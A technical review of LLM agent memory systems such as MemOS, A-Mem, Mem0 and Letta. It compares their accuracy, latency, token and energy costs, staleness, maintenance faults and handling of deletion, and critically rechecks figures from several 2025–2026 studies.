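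Prompt caching works the same way, except that the provider holds the cache and decides when it expires. To control the cache, MemOS needs software that can read keys and values out of the model and put them back. The MemOS documentation page *KVCacheMemory* describes how to do this with open-weight models in Hugging Face's Transformers library or in vLLM, a program for serving models. A hosted API usually accepts and returns only text, images and similar data, so its customers have to rely on the provider's prompt caching.

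A saved cache works only with the model that produced it, and it is far larger than the text. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, has 80 layers, and for each token every layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that comes to 328 kilobytes per token, or about 2 GB for a text of 6,000 tokens. MemOS can merge several caches, but this may change the model's output, because a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it and each cache was computed without the text of the others.

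Li and colleagues measured the time to the first output token with three open-weight models, three memory lengths and three question lengths. They used the Transformers library on one H800 graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, and loaded the caches onto it in advance. The table shows five of the nine length combinations.

| Memory (tokens) | Question (tokens) | M/(M + Q) | Qwen3-8B, text (s) | Qwen3-8B, cache (s) | Time saved, Qwen3-8B | Time saved, Qwen2.5-72B |
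|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,064 | 167 | 97% | 2.04 | 0.12 | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| 2,773 | 303 | 90% | 1.08 | 0.16 | 85.1% | 79.2% |
| 6,064 | 953 | 86% | 2.37 | 0.50 | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| 583 | 167 | 78% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| 583 | 953 | 38% | 0.51 | 0.39 | 23.0% | 23.8% |

The measured savings follow the order the formula predicts but are somewhat smaller than predicted, which is expected because some of the work does not depend on prompt length. Both methods produced identical output.

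The absolute times are harder to trust. Qwen3-8B took 0.93 seconds to build the cache for 6,064 tokens and another 0.12 seconds to start answering the short question, or 1.05 seconds in total. With the same text and question in an ordinary prompt, it took 2.04 seconds, although it had no more tokens to process, so the text condition seems to have been slower than necessary. If the ordinary prompt had taken 1.05 seconds, the saving would be 89% instead of 94%. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, took only 0.96 seconds on this text prompt. The weights of Qwen2.5-72B also take up about 144 GB at the usual precision, so that model could not have fitted on the GPU without compression or some storage elsewhere.

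*KVCacheMemory* also gives results from later tests with vLLM, using 500 to 2,000 tokens of memory and prompts of 500 to 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Hardware | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16 RTX 4090 GPUs | 14% to 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 H800 GPUs | −6% to 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 16% to 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 H800 GPUs | 13% to 48% |

On the four H800s, the cache never saved the larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, more than 19 milliseconds, and with some short memories it made the model slightly slower. Part of the reason may be a flawed comparison, because vLLM can reuse matching prefixes automatically and the model may have had a cache in both conditions. This would help explain why, with 2,000 tokens of memory and a 4,000-token prompt, it took only 99 milliseconds in the no-cache condition while Qwen3-32B took 451, even though each GPU held a similar share of its model.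 Either way, the large savings in the 2025 paper do not carry over to every serving system.

### The LoCoMo comparison

Li and colleagues tested a June 2025 version of MemOS on all of LoCoMo's question categories except the adversarial one. They compared it with the full-context baseline, flat retrieval and four other memory systems, including LangMem and Zep. All of them used GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, and an LLM judge marked the answers.

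| Method | Memory tokens per answer | Judge's score, temporal | Judge's score, overall | F1, overall | Median time per answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 1,593 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 44.4 | 4.9 |
| Full context | 22,636 | not given | 71.6 | not given | 2.3 |
| Mem0 | 1,171 | 52.3 | 64.6 | 43.5 | 4.9 |
| Flat retrieval, two 8,192-token chunks | up to 16,384 | not given | 58.2 | not given | 2.3 |
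| Flat retrieval, two 256-token chunks | 512 | not given | 56.5 | not given | 1.5 |
| LangMem | 165 | 24.1 | 55.8 | 39.2 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI's memory feature | 4,077 | 28.3 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 1.2 |
| Zep | 2,318 | 19.1 | 41.6 | 26.9 | 9.8 |

MemOS beat full context by 1.7 points with a fourteenth of the tokens, a good result for a memory module. It also led the other memory systems in every category by the judge's scores, most clearly on temporal questions, where it was 21 points ahead of Mem0. But its overall lead over Mem0 was 8.7 points by the judge's scores and only one point by F1, and Mem0 had the higher F1 on single-hop questions.

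Flat retrieval was at a considerable disadvantage because Li and colleagues let it return only one or two chunks, while MemOS returned 20 records. Even so, flat retrieval with two 256-token chunks outscored LangMem, Zep and OpenAI's feature. The experiment does not show how flat retrieval would have done with the 1,600 tokens that MemOS used.

MemOS was slower than full context in the figures Li and colleagues report, although they write that its latency was significantly lower. The median answer took 4.9 seconds with MemOS and 2.3 with full context, and the 95th percentile was 7.9 seconds against 7.0. Searching the store accounts for about 1.8 seconds of the MemOS median. The remaining three seconds are surprisingly long for a much shorter prompt. MemOS may have made extra model calls or produced longer answers, and a different style of answer could also have affected the judge's marks.

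The MemOS paper also credits the result partly to activation-based memory loading. Such loading seems impossible in this test, because GPT-4o-mini is available only through a hosted API that does not accept KV caches from customers. The LoCoMo scores are therefore evidence only about MemOS's text memory.

### From the papers to the current release

The evidence for the three kinds of memory is very uneven.

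| Part of the design | Test in the 2025 papers | Status in the 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext memory | LoCoMo | Main part of the product |
| Activation memory | Timing of caches built in advance | Available with Transformers and vLLM |
| Automatic choice of text to cache | None; the timing test assumed it | A function of MemScheduler |
| Parameter memory | None | "Coming Soon" |

MemOS's *Parametric Memory (Coming Soon)* describes parametric memory as "under design and prototyping", with the programming interfaces due in future versions. MemOS's *Architecture* marks it the same way, but *Core Concepts* describes it in the present tense as "always on", which could lead a reader to think that it already works. The July paper also proposes a marketplace where, for example, a physician could sell diagnostic experience as an installable memory, but it reports no test of that idea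 either.

Several component names have changed meaning since the papers. A *MemCube*, originally a single record, is now a container for the memory of a whole user or project, with separate files for text, KV caches and an adapter. MemReader now extracts records from conversations and documents when memory is written, whereas the July paper mainly describes it as interpreting requests. MemTensor has trained small models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for this extraction.

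MemScheduler is now a queue of background jobs. According to MemOS's *MemScheduler*, a question can trigger a job that extracts keywords from it, retrieves related records and replaces the contents of working memory, a set of records the system keeps ready. The conversation continues while the job runs, so the results may arrive too late for the current question and help only with the next one.

MemOS's *Changelog* shows that the developers have concentrated on how records are extracted, reconciled and retrieved. Version 2.0.8 of the cloud service enabled automatic checks for duplicate and conflicting records, which the service then merges or archives. The next version improved the recovery of independent facts during conflict resolution, and version 2.0.22 corrected a prompt that extracted too many user preferences. Since version 2.0.20, a search can return the original messages instead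 of the extracted records. The developers recommend this for questions about details, times, quantities or order, which suggests that extraction can lose such information. The most recent entry about KV caches is a compatibility fix in version 2.0.1.

The package page for MemOS 2.0.33, the release available in mid-November 2026, describes a service that stores text, images, records of tool use and personas. It lists neither activation nor parameter memory among the key features. Developers can use the hosted service, run their own server with a graph database and a vector database, or install a plugin for an agent such as OpenClaw. The cloud plugin for OpenClaw retrieves memories before each run of the agent and saves the new messages afterwards, so the agent's model does not have to request either step.

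The same page gives scores of 88.83 on LoCoMo and 89.20 on LongMemEval, which MemTensor measured with its own evaluation software. The LoCoMo score is 15.5 points higher than the one in the 2025 paper. But the page does not name the model that answered the questions or give a full-context score, so a stronger model could account for much of the gain.

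## The cost of building and querying a memory store

A-Mem's reported saving of 85 to 93% and MemOS's fourteenfold shorter prompts are based only on the tokens that the answering model reads from memory. These figures exclude the cost of writing and maintaining records, as well as part of the cost of reading them if the module calls an LLM to plan a search or choose among the results.

*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems and found accuracy results for all of them, some measure of efficiency for only 11, and maintenance costs for none.

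### Counting each stage separately

Huang and colleagues then tested several kinds of memory on all ten LoCoMo conversations, using 1,986 questions. GPT-4o-mini handled the memory operations and Qwen3-8B answered the questions. The table includes two systems that work quite differently from A-Mem. ReadAgent writes a one-sentence summary of each page and has an LLM choose which pages to reread. LightRAG has an LLM extract a graph of entities and relations, then searches both the graph and the original text.

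| System | Write tokens (millions) | Maintenance tokens (millions) | LLM tokens for searching (millions) | Retrieved tokens per question | Time to answer (s) | Time per question, whole run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 406 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 448 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| ReadAgent | 0.3 | 0 | 8.2 | 5,801 | 2.29 | 4.18 |
| A-Mem | 4.6 | 3.2 | 0 | 48 | 0.17 | 6.36 |
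| LightRAG | 33.0 | 0 | 17.8 | 3,021 | 20.68 | 27.84 |
| Full context | 0 | 0 | 0 | whole conversation | 4.13 | 4.55 |

For A-Mem, a count of tokens per answer would include 48 tokens of memory but omit writing and maintenance, which used another 3,900 tokens per question when divided among nearly 2,000 questions. The ten conversations contain about 160,000 tokens, so A-Mem's writer processed 48 times that many. Two fifths of that was maintenance, mainly rewriting neighbouring notes.

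A-Mem retrieved only 48 tokens, which is suspiciously few. Huang and colleagues set it to return ten notes, and embedding search returned 448 tokens with the same setting. In the original A-Mem experiments, the GPT models received between 1,200 and 2,500 tokens. The version Huang and colleagues tested may have given the model little more than one message, which would also make it answer faster than a normal installation.

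The last two columns show that latency figures are easy to misread. Huang and colleagues' main tables list a "per-query latency" of 6.36 seconds for A-Mem, which is the total run time divided by the number of questions. A user would have waited 0.17 seconds for an answer. A-Mem is slower than full context on the first measure but 24 times faster on the second.

LightRAG saved neither tokens nor time. It used 51 million LLM tokens and 6 million retrieved tokens, more than the roughly 32 million needed to resend the whole conversation with every question. The extra processing had some benefit, since LightRAG had the highest accuracy of the systems tested with Qwen3-8B.

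### Time and energy on longer histories

LoCoMo's conversations are short. For longer histories, Omri and colleagues used the LongMemEval version in MemoryAgentBench, with five histories of about 360,000 tokens each and 60 questions per history. They ran Qwen3-32B and a small embedding model on one H100 GPU and let each system retrieve at most ten records. The totals below cover building all five stores and answering all 300 questions.

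| System | Correct (%) | Total time | Model calls | GPU energy (kJ) | Energy per correct answer (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47.0 | 16 min | 300 | 582 | 4.1 |
| GraphRAG | 46.0 | 1.8 h | 3,215 | 2,082 | 15.1 |
| HippoRAG v2 | 44.3 | 44 min | 2,743 | 1,339 | 10.1 |
| A-Mem | 42.7 | 11.8 h | 19,230 | 14,864 | 116.1 |
| Embedding search | 39.8 | 14 min | 610 | 495 | 4.1 |
| SimpleMem | 36.0 | 3.9 h | 4,447 | 5,481 | 50.7 |
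| Mem0 | 32.0 | 4.0 h | 4,538 | 4,878 | 50.8 |
| Letta | 27.7 | 14.4 h | 18,394 | 15,429 | 185.9 |
| MIRIX | 20.0 | 6.0 h | 7,655 | 8,678 | 144.6 |

BM25 called a model only to answer the questions. A-Mem made 64 times as many calls, or about one for every 95 tokens of history, and used 26 times as much energy (4.1 kilowatt-hours compared with 0.16). The call counts seem to include calls to the embedding model, because embedding search made 610 calls but needs an LLM for only 300 of them.

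The last column shows total energy divided by the number of correct answers, so a system does badly if it uses a lot of energy or gets few answers right. Letta used only slightly more energy than A-Mem overall, but 60% more per correct answer because it got fewer answers right. Mem0 used a third of A-Mem's energy but still needed 12 times as much per correct answer as BM25.

These results are much stronger evidence about cost than about accuracy. BM25 beat A-Mem by 13 questions out of 300, which could easily be chance. The limit of ten records also gave the systems very different amounts of text. Omri and colleagues fed the histories in as chunks of 4,096 tokens. If BM25 indexed those chunks whole, ten of them would add about 41,000 tokens to the prompt. When a prompt was too long, the experiment cut the number of records to five, which would still add about 20,000 tokens. Ten A-Mem notes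 might hold only ten messages. A limit on tokens would have made the comparison fairer.

The table has no full-context row because a history of 360,000 tokens does not fit into Qwen3-32B's context window. The experiment therefore cannot show whether any of these modules used less energy than rereading the whole history would.

Huang and colleagues also ran A-Mem and BM25 on the same benchmark, using different hardware from the first group and GPT-4o-mini to write the memories. With Qwen3-32B answering the questions, A-Mem took 19.5 hours and scored 49.0%, while BM25 took 37 minutes and scored 49.7%. Two independent groups have thus found that A-Mem takes many hours on five histories of this length and is no more accurate than keyword search.

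The ranking of the other systems varies more between studies. Omri and colleagues found that A-Mem took three times as long as Mem0, but on LoCoMo, Huang and colleagues needed 11.8 hours and 8,984 LLM calls for Mem0 and 3.5 hours and 5,580 calls for A-Mem. The size of the input units probably explains much of the difference. Mem0 can extract facts from a 4,096-token chunk in one call, whereas A-Mem splits the chunk into individual turns and annotates each one. Mem0 loses that advantage when messages arrive one at a time, as in a real conversation. Zep took 23.1 hours on LoCoMo, and MemGPT took 16.3. Neither group measured MemOS.

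### Why construction is mostly prefill

The models that write memories in A-Mem and Mem0 read instructions, messages and old records but produce only short annotations or facts, so most of the tokens are input. Omri and colleagues found that generated tokens made up a median of 4.6% of all construction tokens across the systems. The share was 0.9% for Letta and 28.5% for SimpleMem, which writes longer entries. Embedding models add only input tokens, since they generate no text.

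Even when most of a call's tokens are input, prefill can take less time than generating the output, because a GPU can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one after another. Suppose a call reads 2,000 tokens at 10,000 per second and writes 96 at 50 per second. Output is 4.6% of the tokens but takes 1.9 of the 2.1 seconds.

Many modules also have to make their calls in sequence. Mem0 must embed each fact and compare it with the store before determining whether to add it, and the result may affect how it handles the next one. During Mem0's construction, the GPU's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic, were active only 12% of the time. HippoRAG v2 does not revise old records, so it can send about 510 texts to the embedding model in one call. The difference remained on eight H100s running the much larger Qwen3-235B, where Mem0's construction took 8.9 hours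 and HippoRAG v2's took 40 minutes.

A GPU with so much spare capacity can build stores for several users at once. When Omri and colleagues ran ten Mem0 builds together, they completed 9.6 times as many per hour, while power rose only from 342 to 431 watts. If those are averages over the whole run, each store took about 13% of the energy of one built alone. Sharing a GPU therefore appears to reduce construction energy, although Omri and colleagues describe that energy as fixed and say scheduling cannot reduce it.

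The table above therefore describes a GPU that serves one user at a time. A busy service could probably run A-Mem with much less energy per user, since its calls are also sequential. However, Omri and colleagues tested only Mem0 and HippoRAG v2 under that kind of load. HippoRAG v2 gained only 40% in throughput because it already kept the GPU busy. BM25 would benefit too, since a server can answer several questions in one batch.

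Even so, sharing a GPU would not close the gap in construction energy. For one history, building the index took 32 joules with BM25, 99 kilojoules with HippoRAG v2 and 1,050 kilojoules with Mem0. Mem0's construction used nine times as much energy as BM25 needed to build its index and answer all 60 questions. Sharing a GPU among ten users might reduce Mem0's figure to about 140 kilojoules, which is still thousands of times the energy BM25 used to build its index.

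### How costs grow with the history

Omri and colleagues extended one user's history from 64,000 to about a million tokens. In A-Mem, Letta and MIRIX, the number of LLM tokens used to build the memory store grew faster than the history, so the average message took more tokens to store when the history was longer. Letta's use rose especially steeply beyond 256,000 tokens.

They attribute this to the growing store. Before it writes anything, an LLM that controls its own memory may search for related records, read them and decide whether to merge or rewrite them, and a larger store gives it more to consider. Suppose that writing a record takes 2,000 tokens plus two more for every record already stored. The total for n records is then

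2,000n + n(n − 1)

which is 3 million tokens for 1,000 records and 8 million for 2,000. The second term is quadratic, like the cost of resending a growing conversation, so the module brings back on the write path the kind of growth that it was meant to remove from the prompt.

This explanation fits Letta well. Letta includes its core memory in every model call, and the model can keep requesting searches and edits, each of which leads to another call. The explanation fits A-Mem less well, because A-Mem compares a new message with a fixed number of neighbours, k, however large the store is. A-Mem's cost per message could still rise if the neighbours' descriptions grew longer with each revision, or if a fuller store contained closer matches and triggered more rewriting. Omri and colleagues do not separate these causes.

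Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that A-Mem's growth is moderate. On the MemoryAgentBench task about changing facts, they increased the history 44-fold, from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. A-Mem's total time per question, including construction, rose about 26- to 32-fold, from 2.35 seconds to between 60 and 75. These figures measure time rather than tokens and include the fixed time for answering, but they show no sign of quadratic growth over this range. BM25 and embedding search stayed below ten seconds.

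Search time hardly increased as the history grew in any of the systems that Omri and colleagues tested, because an index can find close matches without examining the whole store in detail. Disk space grew roughly in proportion to the history. At a million tokens, one user's store took up about 62 MB with HippoRAG v2, 12 MB with Mem0 and 7 MB with embedding search. Storage on this scale costs little compared with the LLM calls, but no system in the study deletes old material by default.

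Storage figures from different studies are hard to compare because they do not always count the same things. Huang and colleagues report 3.6 MB for embedding search on LoCoMo and 0.18 MB for A-Mem, which also embeds its notes. An embedding of 1,536 numbers takes up 6,144 bytes at four bytes each, so 0.18 MB would hold only 29 of them. The A-Mem figure almost certainly leaves out the embeddings. The scaling test in the original A-Mem paper counted only the embeddings, since its figures matched their size.

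### How long a question takes

Memory modules have their clearest advantage once they are built and a user asks about a long history. On the 360,000-token histories, Omri and colleagues measured an average of 38 seconds for a full-context answer from GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's API, and less than 0.1 seconds for Mem0. Most of the modules had similar or better accuracy than full context.

The 0.1 seconds is probably not the time to a finished answer. Omri and colleagues describe it as retrieval plus generation, but a hosted model usually needs longer than that to produce even a short reply. In a separate test on local hardware, they measured the time to the first output token, and Mem0 again took about 0.1 seconds. Averaged over all the MemoryAgentBench datasets with GPT-4o-mini, Mem0 took 2.2 seconds per question. That average is a safer guide to what a user would experience, though it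 comes from a different mix of tasks. It would make Mem0 about 17 times faster than the 38-second baseline, rather than 380 times.

The advantage also depends on the length of the history. In MemOS's own LoCoMo test, with conversations of roughly 20,000 tokens, full context was faster than MemOS. A module saves time only if searching takes less time than the prefill it avoids, and a short history needs little prefill.

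Some modules are slow to search. SimpleMem plans its search, queries several indexes and may reflect on the results before searching again. It took 22.6 seconds to reach the first output token in the local test and averaged 18.4 seconds over all the datasets. BM25 averaged 7.4 seconds on the same datasets, longer than Mem0, probably because BM25's chunks put much more text in the prompt than Mem0's short facts.

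Response times also vary more when an LLM takes part in the search. Omri and colleagues compared the median response time with the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of questions are answered. The 95th percentile was about 1.3 times the median for BM25 and embedding search, 3.9 times for Letta, and 5.9 times for GraphRAG, which had the widest spread.

### Local and global maintenance

Zhou and colleagues argue that cost depends mainly on how much of the store a new message can change. MemTree, for example, keeps memories in a tree whose upper nodes summarise the ones below. A new memory changes only the summaries on the path from its leaf to the root. In a tree with 1,000 leaves and ten branches at each node, that means three summaries. A system that reorganises its whole graph or rewrites its whole memory must process much more, and the amount grows with the store.

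Eight systems were compared on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and time was then measured on LongBench, a set of questions about long documents. The time per question includes the time spent building the memory store, divided by the number of questions. The utility score combines six accuracy measures, each rescaled so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100.

| System | Utility score | LoCoMo and LongMemEval (s per question) | LongBench (s per question) |
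|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 48.3 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| MemoChat | 28.0 | 15.4 | 460.2 |
| MemTree | 63.5 | 15.9 | 116.7 |
| A-Mem | 57.7 | 17.9 | 552.1 |
| MemoryOS | 82.0 | 28.6 | 490.0 |
| Mem0 | 21.4 | 35.9 | 374.2 |
| Cognee | above 84 | 116.5 | not given |
| Zep | above 84 | 155.1 | not given |

LightMem, which compresses segments of the conversation and adds them to a log, was by far the fastest. MemTree was more accurate and slightly faster than A-Mem. Cognee and Zep, which maintain graphs, were the most accurate but took more than 30 times as long as LightMem.

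The figures only partly support the argument. A-Mem rewrites only the nearest neighbours of a new note, and Mem0 compares a new fact with ten old ones. Both updates are local in the ordinary sense, yet A-Mem was the slowest system on LongBench. The number of LLM calls for each piece of text seems to matter at least as much as how far a change can spread. LongBench also pairs each document with its own question, so all the work of building a memory store goes towards answering one question. The eight systems also differ in many ways besides maintenance, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of maintenance.

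MemOS, which two of the study's authors helped develop, performs well in the accuracy parts of the study but is missing from the cost comparison. MemoryOS is a separate system from another group, despite the similar name.

### Moving work between insertion and retrieval

A designer can often choose whether a memory system does work when a message arrives or when a question is asked. BM25 and Mem0 are near the two extremes. Averaged over the MemoryAgentBench datasets, BM25 took under a second to build its index and 7.4 seconds to answer each question, while Mem0 took 4,108 seconds to build its memory and 2.2 seconds per question. Mem0 would have to answer roughly 800 questions to make up for its longer construction time, and it was right only 26.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for BM25.

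In *Neuromem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such choices one at a time. They mixed insertions and questions in chronological order, as a working agent would meet them, instead of building the whole store first. The table shows how adding an LLM step to a simple store, which keeps segments of conversation in a queue, affected results on LoCoMo. The times cover only the stage that each step belongs to, and F1 is the average over five rounds as the history grew.

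| Added step | When it runs | Time without (s) | Time with (s) | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise each message | Insertion | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.342 | 0.343 |
| Rewrite messages as subject–relation–object triples | Insertion | 0.15 | 1.55 | 0.342 | 0.131 |
| Update or delete conflicting records | After insertion | under 0.001 | 1.98 | 0.341 | 0.342 |
| Split the question into parts | Retrieval | 0.16 | 2.21 | 0.341 | 0.328 |

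Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory systems mostly shift overhead between insertion and retrieval instead of removing it. The table supports the simpler criticism that these steps added time at insertion or retrieval without improving the answers. It does not show that work at insertion reduced the overhead of retrieval.

A one-billion-parameter model carried out the LLM steps, so a stronger model might have done better. Zhang and colleagues repeated the triple-rewriting test on part of LoCoMo with the much larger Qwen-Plus and a different store, and F1 still fell from 0.389 to 0.163. With Llama-3-8B, using several versions of each query raised F1 by 0.7 points over a simple heuristic but took 1.3 seconds per question.

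The test of updating and deleting records is less informative because, as Huang and colleagues point out, none of LoCoMo's question categories is about a fact that changed, so resolving conflicts had little chance to help. A rule that removes old records by age reached the same F1 as the LLM in 0.06 seconds. For an assistant whose users often change their plans or preferences, the LLM's extra two seconds might be worthwhile, particularly if the module can do the work while nobody is waiting.

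## Running a memory store beside an agent: delays, model requirements and upkeep

Running a memory module in the background, while nobody is waiting, requires software to schedule its work, run it and detect failures. An agent that keeps its history in context needs little more than a saved transcript and a rule for shortening it. A module that uses an LLM to write records adds at least five parts, each of which can fail independently.

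| Part | Purpose | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction prompt and writer | Pick out what to keep from each message | The prompt asks for personal preferences, so the LLM drops an order number |
| Embedding service | Turn records and questions into vectors | A new embedding model makes all the old vectors useless |
| Databases | Hold text, vectors and links | An update reaches one database and misses another |
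| Scheduler | Start writes, and retry those that fail | A question arrives before the last session is in the store |
| Deletion rules | Remove a message and whatever the LLM made from it | A summary still contains the deleted message |

One memory module may need several databases. MIRIX requires PostgreSQL with a vector extension, and a self-hosted MemOS needs a graph database and a vector database. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that runs on the user's own hardware with six SQLite databases plus vector and graph indexes.

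### Waiting for a write, or answering without it

If a question arrives before the module has written the previous session to the store, the agent can wait for the write to finish or answer from the store as it is. Omri and colleagues measure the effect of not waiting as staleness, the number of past sessions missing from the store when a question arrives (zero for a fresh store).

They tested both choices on 20 physics tasks from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later sessions depend on results from earlier ones. They recorded how long each system took in each session, then replayed those times with a new session arriving every five seconds. BM25 wrote a session in about a millisecond. Mem0 and MIRIX typically took about ten seconds, and their slowest writes took more than 100 seconds because one input set off several rounds of consolidation.

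Suppose that each session takes one second to answer and ten seconds to write, and that the module writes sessions in order.

| Session | Arrives (s) | Starts, if the agent waits (s) | Delay (s) | Staleness, if it does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 33 | 18 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 44 | 24 | 3 |
| 20 | 95 | 209 | 114 | 10 |

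If the agent waits for each memory write to finish, a session takes 11 seconds while a new one arrives every five, so the delay grows by six seconds per session. If it doesn't wait, it answers the twentieth question from a store that lacks ten of the 19 earlier sessions. To keep up, the agent would have to answer and write within five seconds. In the replay, BM25 and embedding search stayed up to date whether or not the agent waited. SimpleMem, MIRIX, Letta, Mem0 and A-Mem fell behind when it did not wait.

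Five seconds is a harsh test for a chat assistant, whose user may not return for hours, but plausible for an agent that moves straight from one subtask to the next. The replay measured only timing, so it does not show how many answers would have been wrong. One remedy is to put the sessions not yet written to the store into the prompt as plain text. This works well for one or two sessions, but with ten the agent is again resending much of its history.

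According to AWS's *memory types*, Amazon's managed memory service saves the raw conversation first, then extracts and consolidates records in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. Applications used to have to keep checking for new records, but the service now sends a message whenever it creates or changes one (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces streaming notifications for long-term memory*, 2026).

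More hardware does little to shorten the wait for a single user. *MemForest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long four systems took to store a conversation of about 20,000 tokens on one H100 GPU. EverMemOS, which cuts the conversation into episodes, was the fastest at 15 minutes, Mem0 took 19, and Zep was the slowest at 53. The paper also recorded which LLM calls depended on earlier ones and calculated how fast each system could build its store with unlimited parallel calls. The largest speedup was 1.6-fold, which would still leave Mem0 at about 12 minutes, because each write depends on the one before. Sharing a GPU among ten Mem0 users, as Omri and colleagues did, therefore serves more people per hour but doesn't make any one user's store ready sooner.

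The MemForest system avoids much of this delay. It extracts facts from two turns at a time without reading the store, so it can process many pairs at once. It keeps summaries in a tree and recomputes each one from the items directly below it, not from the previous version of the summary. On LoCoMo it built stores 8.8 times as fast as EverMemOS and was about as accurate (84.1% against 84.2%). Long write times are therefore partly due to how the older systems order their calls. However, MemForest's summaries can be out of date. If a summary call fails, the previous summary stays until a later refresh, and the refresh function can finish without updating every summary. An application that depends on current summaries has to check that they were updated.

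### How capable the writer has to be

Writing accounts for most of the LLM calls in many modules, so a team may want a small, cheap model for this job. Omri and colleagues tested this by keeping GPT-4o-mini as the reader and trying writers from GPT-4o-mini down to Qwen3-1.7B. GraphRAG stayed at 47 to 48% accuracy throughout, while Mem0, SimpleMem and A-Mem lost accuracy gradually. MIRIX failed completely with Qwen3-1.7B because it passes information between several sub-agents through tool calls that must follow an exact format. The small model could not produce these calls reliably, and the reader found nothing useful in the resulting store.

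Some writes can destroy stored facts even when average performance declines only gradually. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on public facts that change over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. In one system, ERASE, an LLM looks at the five stored facts nearest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. On 150 facts, the reader model answered 98.0% of questions correctly when GLM-4.6 maintained the store, and 86.7% when the smaller Qwen2.5-14B did. The smaller model had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement did not mention.

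A larger model did not always write a better store. In LangMem, the same reader got 61.3% right when GLM-4.6 wrote the store, merging old and current values into chronologies, and 83.3% when Qwen2.5-14B wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that the writing model also affected what MemForest stored. With Qwen3-30B, 70% of the stored facts came from the assistant's side of the conversation. With Gemma-4-12B, only 12% did, and accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell from 84% to 46%. A team that changes the writing model therefore has to test the store again, and the records a bad model wrote remain after the team replaces it.

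### Competition for the model server

Background writes can slow down live questions if both use the same model server. A large write takes up processing time and KV-cache space that a question may need. If the server reads 10,000 input tokens per second and ten writes of 4,000 tokens each are ahead of a question, the user waits four seconds before the server starts on the question.

The embedding server can have the same problem. If Mem0 and GraphRAG share one, Mem0's request to embed a single fact may wait behind a GraphRAG call with about 310 texts.

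Omri and colleagues recommend limiting the rate of writes or postponing them when they would interfere with questions. Postponing writes makes the store more stale, however, so a team that needs both fast answers and fresh memory may have to pay for a second server. The amount of interference is uncertain, because Omri and colleagues infer it from the pattern of calls, and their shared-server test ran builds alongside other builds, not alongside live questions.

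### Storage and rebuilding for 100,000 users

Storage is a minor problem even for a large service. Omri and colleagues project that for 100,000 users, each with a history of a million tokens, embedding search would need about 0.7 terabytes and HippoRAG v2 about 6.2. A few ordinary disks could hold either, although backups would multiply the space needed.

Rebuilding the stores would be a much larger job. When a team improves its extraction prompt, existing records keep their old form until the writer processes the history again. Mem0 needed 48 minutes for each history of 360,000 tokens. At that rate, a rebuild for 100,000 users would take 80,000 GPU-hours, or about 8,300 if ten users shared each GPU as efficiently as in the test. Embedding search built five such stores in under a minute, so the same job would take 330 GPU-hours or less. A rebuild also requires the original messages, so a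 team that keeps only the extracted facts cannot rebuild its stores.

### Getting a system to work

Omri and colleagues had to adapt most of the LLM-based systems before they could compare them:

- **Mem0:** Its standard prompt looks for personal information. In tasks where the agent learns numbered categories from examples, they replaced it with a prompt that keeps the numbers, since a record without them would be useless.
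- **SimpleMem:** They rewrote the extraction prompts to accept text other than dialogue.
- **A-Mem:** They combined short fragments of non-dialogue text into larger notes, and used plain-text prompts instead of a strict data format with local models.
- **Letta:** They cut the input into chunks of 512 tokens instead of 4,096 to avoid overflowing the context window. They also capped repeated tool calls, because local models could otherwise make hundreds of duplicate ones, and changed the system prompt for each type of task.

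Omri and colleagues describe these changes as the minimum needed for compatibility. A company with one chat product might need fewer, because most of these memory systems were designed for conversation. An agent that works with code, tables or tool output is more likely to need them. The paper lists no comparable changes for BM25 or embedding search.

A system can also run without errors while an important feature has no effect. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid in Murshed's test, but its default search did not use those marks. Once the search put valid facts first, correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Upgrades can cause problems too. One Mem0 upgrade removed the UPDATE feature, so any team relying on it would have had to notice the change.

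Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten such faults in their own system. One component was supposed to learn which search methods gave useful results, but its estimates had not changed after 5,657 uses because two parts of the software used different identifiers and the feedback never reached it. Searches still returned plausible records, which made the fault hard to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), an eight-week record of failures in a production agent system, suggests that tests alone will not catch such problems. Thousands of tests prevented none of the new silent failures in that system, and the best detector was a person reading the output. The record covers the whole agent system, not just its memory.

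### Deleting a message and its copies

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who tells an agent her new door code. That evening, the agent saves the code as a fact and includes it in a summary of the day. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile entry that also contains the code. If Alice asks the agent to forget her message and the software deletes only that message, these three copies remain. Backups may hold more, and version 2.2.1 of Mem0's library copies the text of a deleted memory into a separate, unencrypted history database.

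Many systems make little attempt to delete records. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that the most common form of forgetting is to rank old records lower, which leaves them in the store.

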